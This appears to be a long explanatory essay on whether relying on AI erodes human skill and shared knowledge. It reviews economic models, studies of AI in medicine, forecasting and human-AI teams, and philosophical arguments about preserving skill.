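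Suppose an executive who expects to stay for three years decides how the purchasing department uses AI. Caosun and Aral model this executive with a discount rate of 0.33. With the other values unchanged, the executive gives AI 26% of the work. Output rises to 1.19 at first but eventually falls to 0.93. At the executive's discount rate, AI raises the value of output by about 7%. For a worker with a discount rate of 0.1, lifetime value falls to 9.97, just below the 10 expected without AI.

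That loss is tiny, but the calculation assumes the worker keeps the full value of what they produce. A purchasing manager on a fixed salary may receive little of the early gain and still take the weakened skill to the next job. Workers who can easily change jobs have more reason and more power to resist. Caosun and Aral contrast a software engineer in a city with many employers, whose skill lets them leave, with one in a company town.

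The outcome can be much worse for beginners. If AI helps weaker workers most (β below 1), they use it most, lose skill and then need it even more. In one of the paper's illustrations, workers who start above a third of their potential eventually reach all of it, while those who start below that lose their skill entirely. A short-sighted manager raises that threshold. The trainee buyer could therefore become permanently dependent on a tool that does not harm the purchasing manager.

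### How realistic are the assumptions?

The AI in these examples never improves. If α rose from 1 to above 1.25, the predicted loss would become a gain. Output takes seven years to fall below its starting level, so AI has that long to improve. At the pace of recent progress, many firms would never see the loss. But better AI would also lead people to use it more. If α reached 2.75, the best choice would be to hand over all the work, and skill would fall to zero while output rose.

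*The Capability Transfer* extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff and an AI that keeps improving. In its forecast, output is unaffected until 2032, when the firm begins to run short of senior people for the work AI can't do. The loss of output reaches 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The forecast depends on an assumed rate of adoption and on the assumption that people become senior only by doing work the AI doesn't cover. It also builds on the April 2026 first version of Caosun and Aral's paper, which they have since revised.

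The assumption that skill falls in proportion to AI use fits the evidence poorly. In the model, with κ at 0.3, doctors who used AI for half of their colonoscopies would lose about 4% of their skill in three months. Detection in the Polish study fell by about a fifth, while the Japanese and Norwegian studies found no clear fall. The senior patent lawyers in the American trial got better at reviewing drafts without AI, which can't happen in the model. Caosun and Aral acknowledge that their assumptions rule out AI that builds skill.

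How fast skill fades also matters, because people have the most reason to ignore slow losses. Tatel's estimate for the loss of accuracy corresponds to a κ of about 1.3. At that rate, the damage arrives soon enough for the decision-maker to care about it, so a permanent loss occurs only if α is between 0.93 and 1.07.

Real people don't calculate an optimal level of AI use. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) instead models people who rely on AI more when it seems to do better than they do, and less when it seems to do worse. Everyone in the model ends up either highly skilled and independent or unskilled and reliant, depending on their skill and habits at the start. A more capable AI leaves more people unskilled and reliant, and the problem takes longer to become apparent.

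However, Huang and Vishnoi also assume that a person who never used AI would eventually perform perfectly. The AI in their model always falls short of that, so relying on it has to be worse in the long run. If the AI chooses suppliers better than the purchasing manager ever would, the manager could lose the skill without the firm's decisions getting worse.

### When is a fallback worth paying for?

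Singh and colleagues treat AI progress as two separate things. Capability is how good the AI's work is when it functions, and reliability is how often it functions. Their model covers workers who are less capable than the AI, so involving them lowers output today. The firm's only reason to do so, if workers can't leave, is to have someone competent when the AI fails. Expected output is

(1 − π)[c + vh(s − c)] + πs

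where π is the chance of failure, c is the AI's capability, s is the worker's skill, h is how much the firm involves the worker, and v is how strongly that involvement affects the result.

Suppose the AI handles 90% of contracts well when it works but fails 5% of the time, the purchasing manager alone would handle 60% well, and v is 0.1. If the manager steps in only when the AI fails, the firm handles 88.5% of contracts well. If the manager is fully involved, this falls to about 85.7%. If a year of involvement raised the manager's own rate from 60% to 80%, the firm would gain one percentage point a year, so it would need almost three years at the higher level to make up for the loss.

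A reliable AI makes this worse because the firm needs its fallback less often and the worker gets less practice. In the model, the involvement needed to keep skill from falling is γ/(φπ + γ), where γ is the speed of forgetting, φ is the speed of learning and π is the AI's failure rate. With the values Singh and colleagues use as an illustration, γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, a worker has to be 57% involved to stay in practice if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% involved if it fails 5% of the time. If the failure rate stays below about one in seven, the firm lets skills decline in every worker less capable than the AI.

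When the firm pays for practice, it gives most of it to the least skilled workers. They learn the most from each hour, and raising their skill adds less to the wage bill. The firm wants workers who are just good enough to take over from the AI, so it lets the skills of better workers decline towards that level.

Freedom to change jobs can reverse which workers get the most skill-building work. Where pay scales stop firms from outbidding each other, firms can compete for workers by offering work that builds skill. This appeals most to the more skilled workers, because each improvement adds more to their future wages. A firm might therefore give the most unaided work to the trainee buyer if nobody can leave, but to the purchasing manager if workers can. This happens only if workers care enough about skill when they choose jobs. Otherwise, the possibility that they will leave discourages firms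 from investing in their skill, as Becker would expect. Even two identical firms may end up taking different approaches, with one developing skilled people and the other hiring them.

Two assumptions limit how far this analysis applies to judgment. The first is that a failure costs the firm no more than the value of the tasks it affects. In practice, one bad supplier can stop a factory, and a firm that faced such losses would pay for a fallback at much lower failure rates. The second is that workers who are already as good as the AI keep their skill without practice. This leaves out the expert Bainbridge worried about, who spends years watching a machine.

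### When a better AI produces worse results

In Singh's model, the firm decides how involved its workers are. In practice, workers also choose how hard to try. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows how that choice can cause a better AI to reduce productivity.

A better AI raises everyone's output at their current skill level, but people respond by making less effort, and effort is how they improve. Over time, more of them end up at low skill levels. Average productivity falls if this shift outweighs the AI's direct help.

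The second route doesn't require anyone to lose skill. Suppose the quality of a purchasing decision is x − x²/2, where x is the total work that goes into it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Early work improves the decision more than later work. Without AI, the purchasing manager stops at 0.8, because more work isn't worth the effort. Now suppose an AI contributes 0.5 to nine contracts in ten and nothing to the tenth. The manager has to decide how much work to do without knowing which kind of contract this is.

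The manager's best choice is to do 0.45 less work, which is the AI's average contribution. Total work is then 0.85 on nine contracts in ten and 0.35 on the tenth, where the AI fails. The average is still 0.8, but average quality falls from 0.480 to 0.469 because the contracts where the AI fails lose more quality than the others gain. If the AI's contribution rises to 0.6 and it fails just as often, average quality falls further, to 0.464. In both cases the manager is better off, because the saved effort is worth more to them than the lost quality, but the firm gets worse decisions.

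This result depends on the shape of the quality curve; with other curves, a better AI would help. Still, it suggests that firms should track how badly AI fails as well as how well it performs on average. Aouad and colleagues also recommend remedial training and small obstacles that prompt people to check the AI's work. Firms have a reason to pay for both, because they address the gap between what suits the worker and what suits the firm.

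### Can shared knowledge collapse?

Some of the loss may fall on people outside the firm. A purchasing manager who investigates why a supplier failed learns about that supplier and something about how such firms fail in general. The manager tells colleagues or gives a talk at a trade meeting, and buyers elsewhere benefit without paying.

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models general knowledge as a by-product of the effort people make to learn about their own cases. In the model, good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, but people are rewarded only for what they learn about their own case. When AI supplies advice about the case, people make less effort and add less to general knowledge. With less general knowledge, effort is less rewarding, so people reduce it further.

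If X measures the accuracy of general knowledge, its value in the next period, X′, is given by

1/X′ = 1/(X + C) + Σ²

where C is what everyone's effort adds and Σ² is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. If Σ² is 0.1, contributions of 5 in every period keep X at 5. If accurate AI advice reduced contributions to 1, X would settle at about 2.7, and lower still once people responded to the loss of knowledge by making less effort.

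Whether X falls all the way to zero depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the payoff from it falls. In the model, that payoff is proportional to √X when general knowledge is scarce. If the elasticity of effort is ε, meaning that a 1% fall in the payoff reduces effort by about ε%, then effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). Keeping X from shrinking requires effort proportional to X². As X approaches zero, effort falls below that requirement only if ε/2 is greater than 2, so collapse can sustain itself only if the elasticity is above 4. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the payoff would cut effort by about a third.

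Above an elasticity of 4, a society with plenty of general knowledge can sustain it, but one that falls below a tipping point loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and if AI is accurate enough, society loses all its general knowledge no matter how much it starts with. Below an elasticity of 4, knowledge settles at a positive level, though accurate AI still lowers it. In both cases, improving AI accuracy beyond a certain level makes people worse off in the long run.

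Acemoglu and colleagues therefore consider having a regulator limit the accuracy of AI advice by adding random noise to it. If general knowledge had run low, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely until people had rebuilt that knowledge, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy at the best long-run level. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, says other ways of reducing reliance on AI may also work.

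The case for a moratorium depends on the paper's unusual choice to judge policies by average welfare over an infinite future. This measure gives no weight to the harm done during a temporary moratorium, even one lasting decades, though that harm would matter to patients who went without accurate advice in the meantime.

### What the critics say

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on. It probably varies between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they may keep learning even when AI answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training would make collapse less likely.

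Kallel and El Louadi also argue that AI can add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. It may also make it easier for people to contribute, for instance by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues examine the first possibility in an extension of their model. If AI supplies some general knowledge, the stock of that knowledge can't collapse completely, though more accurate personal advice still reduces it. They expect AI to contribute most where answers can be checked mechanically, as in mathematics. Knowledge about how suppliers behave in a crisis is harder to produce that way.

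*Your LLM needs a grandmother*, by Hollis Robbins, argues that the model of knowledge collapse leaves out older experts. Everyone in the model is the same age and learns only for private reward, whereas real societies have senior people who teach, write and correct others' mistakes because they care about their successors or their reputation. Robbins points out that even a few such people would rule out total collapse without anyone having to weaken the AI. This is correct, because the mathematics is the same as for knowledge supplied by AI, but a small contribution could still leave society with very little general knowledge.

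Another weakness is the assumption that advice about a particular case has no value to someone without general knowledge. A manager who knows nothing about supply chains can still sign the contract the AI recommends, and it might be the right one. The assumption is more reasonable where people have to adapt the advice or notice when it doesn't apply.

Kallel and El Louadi consider the cap on accuracy politically unworkable on a global scale. No company wants to make its product worse, a country that imposed a cap alone would fall behind, and regulators would struggle to define accuracy, let alone verify it. They favour helping people pool what they learn, which also improves welfare in the original model. But pooling offers limited protection because, for very large communities, the accuracy that society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people sharing knowledge.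 Doubling the tolerable accuracy would therefore require squaring the size of the community.

The evidence that shared knowledge is shrinking comes mainly from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. *The Capability Transfer* reports that users posted more than 200,000 questions a month at the site's peak in 2014, and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline had begun before ChatGPT, and some discussion may have moved to places researchers can't see, such as private chats and company wikis.

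If a decline in shared knowledge made AI advice worse, programming should be among the first fields to show it, but there is no sign of that yet. Singh and colleagues report that AI wrote about three-quarters of Google's new code in 2026, up from about half in late 2025. This doesn't refute Acemoglu's equations, which treat the AI's accuracy as fixed, but it does count against the stronger warning, which Kallel and El Louadi set out as a test, that AI will eventually degrade the knowledge it depends on.

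### Who trains the next experts?

Robbins's older experts had to learn from someone. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's senior people direct AI well because they spent years developing their judgment, and that fewer juniors are now getting the same start.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, explains why the market may not preserve skill. Much of what experts know is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words, and novices learn it by working beside them. In Becker's account, novices would pay for this training through lower wages. But a wage can't fall below zero, and few novices have savings. They can't easily borrow either, because a lender can't repossess what someone has learned. They can therefore offer only their labour in exchange for training, and AI reduces the value of that labour.

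Suppose the best purchasing manager in an industry needs four trainees to compare quotations and check delivery records. With AI, the manager needs only two. The other two find jobs with weaker managers, who can now afford to hire. Total output rises, and no trainee is out of work. But in the next generation, only two people have learned from the best manager instead of four, so fewer can teach others what they learned there. Good methods spread more slowly, and growth can fall even though the number of entry-level jobs hasn't.

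AI could also maintain or increase demand for trainees. If it saves the best manager enough time to run twice as many projects, the firm may still need four trainees, or more. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, perhaps because current AI saves experts too little time.

*The Capability Transfer* cites US payroll data for workers aged 22 to 25, which measure employment rather than learning. By June 2026, employment of these workers in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. There was no similar gap among experienced workers. But the European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a slower economy, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, thinks language models have played a limited role. American employers also planned to hire 5.6% more graduates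 from the class of 2026 than from the class of 2025.

Even if AI explains the whole gap, young people could be learning elsewhere. Nobody has yet tracked whom they work for instead or how good their new mentors are, which is what matters in Ide's model.

### Which predictions have been tested

The models mostly explain results that researchers already had, and few studies have tested them on new data:

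| Prediction | Source | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy AI use lowers later unaided performance | Caosun and Aral | Mixed results from the colonoscopy studies and the patent-lawyer trial |
| Managers with shorter horizons cause more AI use and more skill loss | Caosun and Aral | None |
| Firms keep their least skilled workers most involved, unless workers move easily | Singh and colleagues | None |
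| People contribute less to shared knowledge when AI answers well | Acemoglu and colleagues | Far fewer questions on Stack Overflow, though some discussion may have moved |
| Automating entry-level work moves novices to weaker mentors | Ide | Fewer young workers in exposed jobs, but no data on mentors |

The second prediction would be fairly easy to test. Caosun and Aral suggest randomly assigning managers to bonuses based on either short-term or multi-year results, then comparing how much AI their teams use and how well those teams work without it. To estimate the elasticity of effort, Kallel and El Louadi propose comparing teams that adopt AI at different times and measuring their public contributions. They acknowledge that this would measure how contributions respond to AI, which isn't quite the elasticity used in the model.

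### Changing who bears the cost

If the person who chooses to use AI also bears all the harm from lost skill, there may be no need to intervene. The case for intervention is stronger when the harm falls on someone who had no say in that choice.

When the worker or a future manager would bear the loss of skill, firms can judge executives over a longer period. Caosun and Aral suggest tying part of a manager's bonus or promotion to how skilled their staff are several years later, much as companies delay share awards or reclaim bonuses when a decision turns out badly. But a purchasing department makes too few decisions to reveal a modest change in judgment, so the bonus would depend mostly on luck unless the firm also tested people without AI.

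Unaided tests are also the only way to tell early whether AI use will do lasting harm, because output rises at first either way. Who sees the results affects who will pay for practice. If the purchasing manager receives a certificate that other employers trust, the manager has more reason to pay, because practice leads to better offers. Those offers give the firm less reason to pay. If the results stay inside the firm, the firm has more reason to pay and the manager has less.

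Neither the firm nor the worker has a reason to pay for benefits that go to strangers. This is the best argument for public funding or compulsory standards. Aviation regulators already require simulator training for pilots, whose passengers would otherwise bear much of the risk, and minimum training requirements in medicine serve a similar purpose. In purchasing, the public benefit is less obvious, and a subsidy would mostly cover what firms could pay for themselves.

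The design of a subsidy for junior staff would matter as much as its size. In Ide's model, places with the best mentors are scarce, and those mentors already have more applicants than they need. A flat payment for each trainee might go mainly to weaker firms that can easily take on more. Paying leading firms for trainees they would otherwise replace with AI would address the shortage more directly, but the government would have to identify those firms.

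## If AI decides better, why keep the human skill?

Where AI makes better decisions than people, it is doubtful that the human skill is worth preserving. A purchasing manager who settles one contract in five without AI would be making worse choices to maintain an ability the firm doesn't need, and a doctor who did the same with patients would be harming them. Some replies to this objection depend on AI's remaining weaknesses, so they lose force as AI improves, but others would hold even if AI always chose well.

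### How AI compares on uncertain decisions

In October 2026, the journal Science published Microsoft's test of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO on 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 36% for general physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

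These cases test decisions under uncertainty as well as medical knowledge. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the set-up in an earlier version of the research. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that isn't in the file, it generates a plausible result. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, one of whom challenges the leading diagnosis.

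The comparison was somewhat unfair to doctors because, in practice, specialists or teams handle cases this difficult, an objection from TechCrunch that the Korean news site iNews24 (2026) repeats. Reference materials had already raised the generalists' score from 22% to 36%, and colleagues might have raised it further. The patients were also simulated, though the researchers plan to test the system next in a Boston hospital's emergency department, according to KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*. Even so, if generalists diagnosed 100 such patients alone to stay in practice, about 47 more would get a wrong diagnosis than if the AI diagnosed them.

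AI has also caught up in forecasting. In the summer of 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). A year earlier, they had led by 20 points. The choice of bot still matters, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also outscored every individual bot.

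De Neufville, a forecaster, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes forecasting AI, but the Metaculus results support the same conclusion.

### What people add to a better machine

A natural compromise is to have AI advise and a skilled person make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

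The average conceals a sharp difference. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments shows the contrast clearly because the AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
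| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the AI. If so, skill lets people get more from AI as long as they are better at the task than it is. When they are less skilled than the AI, keeping a person in charge may reduce accuracy.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Both analyses compared people with AI against whichever did better alone in each experiment, which makes the standard slightly harder to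 beat because some of those better results were due to luck.

*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper about overseeing AI, points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall loss or gain among studies from 2022 and 2023. Results were also better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the purchasing department, the AI could estimate the chance of a stoppage while the manager worked out its cost. That would keep the manager in practice at valuing consequences, but not at forecasting.

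### Obsolete skills

People have always stopped practising skills that tools made unnecessary. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that writing would make people forgetful. Few people can now recite an epic poem from memory, but hardly anyone would give up writing to get that ability back. The evidence that calculators did little harm in schools fits the same pattern.

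However, people have also dropped knowledge that they still needed in unusual conditions. From 1795, the British navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice. In the 1860s it switched to limes from the West Indies, which contain much less vitamin C. The mistake went largely unnoticed because steamships had made voyages so short that sailors rarely went without fresh food for long enough to fall ill. Scurvy then struck the British Arctic expedition of 1875.

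The comparison with older tools is also weaker for judgment than for memory or arithmetic. An accountant who stopped adding columns by hand could spend the time advising clients. A manager who stops choosing suppliers can still decide what the firm wants from them, but if AI makes that decision too, the manager's remaining role is less clear.

### Is a reliable tool part of the thinker?

Some philosophers would question whether the manager has lost anything. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a notebook of what he learns. When Otto wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address that someone else would remember. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. If AI plays the same role for the manager, testing the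 manager without it is like testing Otto without his notebook.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* objects that people shouldn't automatically trust a language model, because it can be confidently wrong. Someone who uses one well therefore fails the classic test for an extended mind, which requires automatic trust. This objection will weaken if AI becomes accurate enough to deserve that trust. But a chatbot also differs from Otto's notebook, the standard example of an extended mind. Otto wrote down the facts in his notebook himself, whereas a chatbot gives its users conclusions they have never considered, and the company that runs it can change those conclusions overnight.

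Even if a tool is part of someone's mind, they can still lose it, so Otto has good reason to keep a backup copy of his notebook. The extended-mind view therefore undermines the claim that relying on AI makes people think less, but not the practical case for a fallback.

### Uneven failures

AI's average performance is a poor guide to where it will fail. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the chance of getting all four variants right four times each averaged 85.8%.

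If a model were right 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right with probability 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%. The actual figure is higher, which means that mistakes cluster on particular questions. Asking again may produce the same mistake, but people might learn which kinds of question to answer themselves. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

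The test doesn't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did, even though the researchers had kept only questions that at least three of four people got right. Nobody asked the same person each question four times. Noticing that an AI has miscounted mugs also takes common sense, which people are unlikely to lose by delegating decisions about suppliers.

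AI's failures on professional work are better evidence for preserving expertise. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes GDPval, OpenAI's set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compared AI's work with that of human experts without knowing which was which. They rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than the experts' in just under half of the tasks. Newer models would probably do better, but judging where the AI fell short required people who knew the field.

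AI is similarly uneven at diagnosis. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in which models often got the final diagnosis right but were worse at listing the other possibilities, which a doctor needs while the evidence is still incomplete. Such weaknesses justify keeping the relevant human skill for now, but the forecasting results show how quickly a weakness can disappear.

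### Outages and shared mistakes

Even an AI that is more accurate than people can go offline. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, forcing hospitals to cancel appointments and airlines to cancel flights. A deliberate attack could also take down an AI provider's systems.

For many ambiguous decisions, an AI outage doesn't matter much. The purchasing manager can usually wait until tomorrow, and the firm can subscribe to a second AI service for much less than it costs to keep a person in practice. A person who can take over is more valuable when a decision can't wait, as in an emergency department, or when one failure could disable every other backup.

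Another danger is that an AI working normally can give many users the same bad advice. Suppose 1,000 firms each choose a supplier every year. Each manager working alone has a 10% chance of picking one that fails, and their mistakes are unrelated. An AI would halve the risk to 5%, but because every firm uses the same model, they would all choose well or all choose badly. The managers would produce about 100 failures a year. The AI would average only 50, with none in 19 years out of 20 and 1,000 in the other.

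If total harm rises in proportion to the number of failures, AI halves it. But harm may rise faster, because 1,000 firms looking for a replacement at once may not find one. If harm rises with the square of the number of failures, its expected size is about

Managers: 100² + 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 10,090

AI: 0.05 × 1,000² = 50,000

The more accurate adviser is then about five times as harmful. Real managers copy each other and read the same news, so their mistakes are less independent than this example assumes.

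Using different AI models would make people less likely to all make the same mistake, though perhaps not by much. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Human judgment could add variety, but only if people who can decide independently do so instead of all following the AI.

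### Overseeing work that one can't do

People responsible for an AI's decisions need to understand the work well enough to question those decisions, but that may not be enough. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a review by Green of 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that people largely can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies can give a false sense of security.

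The Microsoft figures suggest why. Suppose a generalist who is right about 36% of hard cases checks an AI that is right about 83%. To keep the calculation simple, assume that their mistakes are unrelated and that they never give the same wrong diagnosis. Out of 100 cases, they would disagree on about 70:

| When they disagree | Cases out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The AI is right | 53 |
| The doctor is right | 6 |
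| Neither is right | 11 |

A doctor who overruled the AI at every disagreement would make things much worse. Ordering another test or asking a specialist at each disagreement would be safer and would cover all 17 of the AI's mistakes, but it would mean looking again at 70 patients. In reality, some cases are hard for both the doctor and the AI, so the doctor would probably be right less often when the AI was wrong.

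Oversight may therefore require a different skill from doing the work. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also cites, AI models argued for opposing answers to a weaker judge who had less information. The debate raised the judge's accuracy from 60% to 88%. In other settings the gains were smaller or absent. If such methods improve, overseers may benefit more from practice at weighing arguments than at making diagnoses alone.

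### Keeping the option open

A firm can stop maintaining a skill at any time but can't quickly recover it. Keeping the skill therefore has what economists call option value, the benefit of avoiding a choice that is hard to reverse.

Suppose it costs £5,000 to keep the purchasing manager in practice for another year. By then, the firm will know whether AI is reliable enough to do without the skill. If it isn't, and the skill has gone, rebuilding it will cost £40,000 in training and bad contracts. Keeping it for the year is worthwhile if

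q × £40,000 > £5,000

where q is the chance that the firm will turn out to need it. The threshold is 12.5%. At a 20% chance, the firm should pay even though the skill will probably prove unnecessary. It should stop paying once experience with the AI has brought the chance low enough.

A skill is hardest to rebuild when nobody is left to teach it. In the 2000s, the United States needed to make more of a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and most of the people who knew it had retired or left. Engineers needed years and tens of millions of dollars to make the material again, partly because the original process had depended on an impurity. The first workers hadn't known the impurity was important, so written instructions alone would not have been enough.

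Option value could justify preserving almost any skill if people exaggerated the chance of needing it. It also doesn't justify keeping everyone in practice. A few skilled people who can teach others may be enough, provided the rest can relearn in time. AI tutors and simulators could make relearning easier, which would reduce the value of keeping the skill.

### Deciding what to value

Other replies apply even if AI makes no mistakes. An AI might predict perfectly what each supplier would do, but somebody would still have to decide how much a promise to an old customer matters. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* distinguishes the ability to make this kind of decision from the ability to check the AI's output, and suggests that people are less likely to lose the first by delegating.

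That may be too optimistic. People often work out their answers to such questions only when they have to choose. The manager may discover how much the promise matters while arguing with the head of production. If the AI settles the trade-off first, the manager may never form a view.

AI might also help people discover what they value. Medicine already has simpler tools for this, called decision aids, which explain a patient's options and include questions about what matters to the patient. A 2024 Cochrane review of 209 studies found that decision aids probably help people make choices that fit their values. An AI could do the same by prompting the manager to consider what a broken promise would mean. Whether people keep this ability may therefore depend less on the AI's accuracy than on whether it prompts them to state their priorities or relies on assumed ones.

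### Moral deskilling

*Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, gives another reason to keep making choices oneself. Vallor argues that people become good partly through practice, as Aristotle thought. They learn to notice what a situation requires, feel appropriately about it and act well by doing so repeatedly. Technology that takes over those situations could leave people less morally capable. Vallor's examples include automated weapons and robots that care for the sick or elderly.

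Suppose the purchasing manager always lets AI decide whether to drop a struggling supplier. The AI may treat suppliers fairly every time, but the manager gets no practice at giving bad news or deciding how much loyalty to show. That lack of practice could matter at home or with colleagues, where no AI makes the decision.

The argument explains how moral ability might decline, but it isn't evidence of a decline. People face moral choices throughout their lives, and practice with family and friends might be enough to maintain the ability. Poor choices can also become habits, so practice doesn't always make people better. Vallor acknowledges that technology could improve moral skills too, for example by prompting people to consider someone they had overlooked.

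The harm to others is a stronger objection. A patient wants the right treatment and has little reason to accept a worse one so that a doctor can develop good character. Practising moral decisions is easier to defend when the person practising bears most of the risk, or when everyone affected would accept any of several options.

### Personal autonomy

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people could lose something essential even if AI always acted in their interests. Krook imagines AI that chooses people's jobs, partners and meals better than they could. Ignoring it would lead to worse outcomes, so people would defer to it and lose the ability to decide. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't manage their own affairs, and argues that nothing could make up for the loss.

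That is an extreme position. People already give up some control to doctors, lawyers and spouses, and most don't regard this as servitude. A person may choose to delegate supplier contracts to have more time for decisions they care about. Krook's comparison with "happy slaves" also leaves out the important difference that a slave can't dismiss the master.

Autonomy depends more on being able to take a decision back than on making every decision oneself. Someone who has delegated their finances for 20 years may be legally free to resume control but no longer understand their options. People therefore have reason to keep enough skill to recognise when an arrangement no longer suits them and to change it, which takes much less practice than matching the AI.

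Krook also assumes that deciding for oneself becomes illogical once AI produces better outcomes. But people may value making the choice themselves as part of the outcome. Someone may reasonably prefer a career they picked to a slightly better one chosen for them. This objection is strongest for decisions about one's own life, and weak for the purchasing manager, who is spending the firm's money.

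### Being needed

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after them, and people will have less power to object, even if no AI seizes power.

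States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many political scientists think governments become less accountable when they don't need their citizens' taxes. Others dispute the evidence, and Norway has remained a democracy with large oil revenues, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. Societies also support young children and people too ill to work. If Kulveit is right, this support may be less secure when hardly anyone is economically necessary, but no society has been in that position.

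Even if the argument is right, preserving skill would not be enough. Nineteenth-century handloom weavers kept their skill and still lost their livelihoods, because power looms could do the work more cheaply. People have leverage when others depend on them. The argument therefore supports laws that reserve certain roles for people, or that spread ownership and political power, more directly than it supports practicing the skill. Skill still matters to those laws, because a human official who can't understand a decision would have legal authority over it but little real control.

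### Which skills merit preserving?

These arguments suggest asking how much harm a failure would do, how quickly people could recover the skill, whether practice improves it, and how far the decision depends on values. The answers differ for route-finding, medical diagnosis and choosing a public policy:

| | Route-finding | Medical diagnosis | Choosing a public policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if the AI fails | Usually a delay | Possibly death | Possibly large and widespread |
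| Would people notice? | Usually, on the way | Sometimes, if the patient gets worse | Often only after years, if at all |
| Recovering the skill | Fairly easy for ordinary journeys | Slow, and needs experienced teachers | Unknown |
| Does practice bring feedback? | Yes, quickly | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Role of values | Small | Moderate, and larger for treatment | Large |
| Who should keep it? | People who travel where failure is dangerous | Enough doctors to cover emergencies, teach and check AI | Officials, representatives and, to some extent, voters |

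Most drivers can let their route-finding skills fade, because if satellite navigation stops working in a city, they can follow signs or ask someone. The possible harm to spatial memory is a reason for more research, but it is too uncertain to justify asking everyone to give up a useful tool. Mountain rescuers and ships' officers are different, because they may have to find their way when the signal has failed and a mistake could kill someone.

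Doctors should preserve some diagnostic skills and could let others go. Generalists have little reason to maintain their ability to solve the rarest cases, since they got only about a third right in Microsoft's test and AI does far better. They should stay able to recognise common emergencies, because patients would still arrive during an AI outage and might not survive a delay. Doctors also need to examine patients and notice what patients don't mention, since the AI in Microsoft's test could only request information from a simulated patient's file. Where AI is clearly more accurate, doctors should practise on recorded or simulated cases so that their mistakes don't harm patients.

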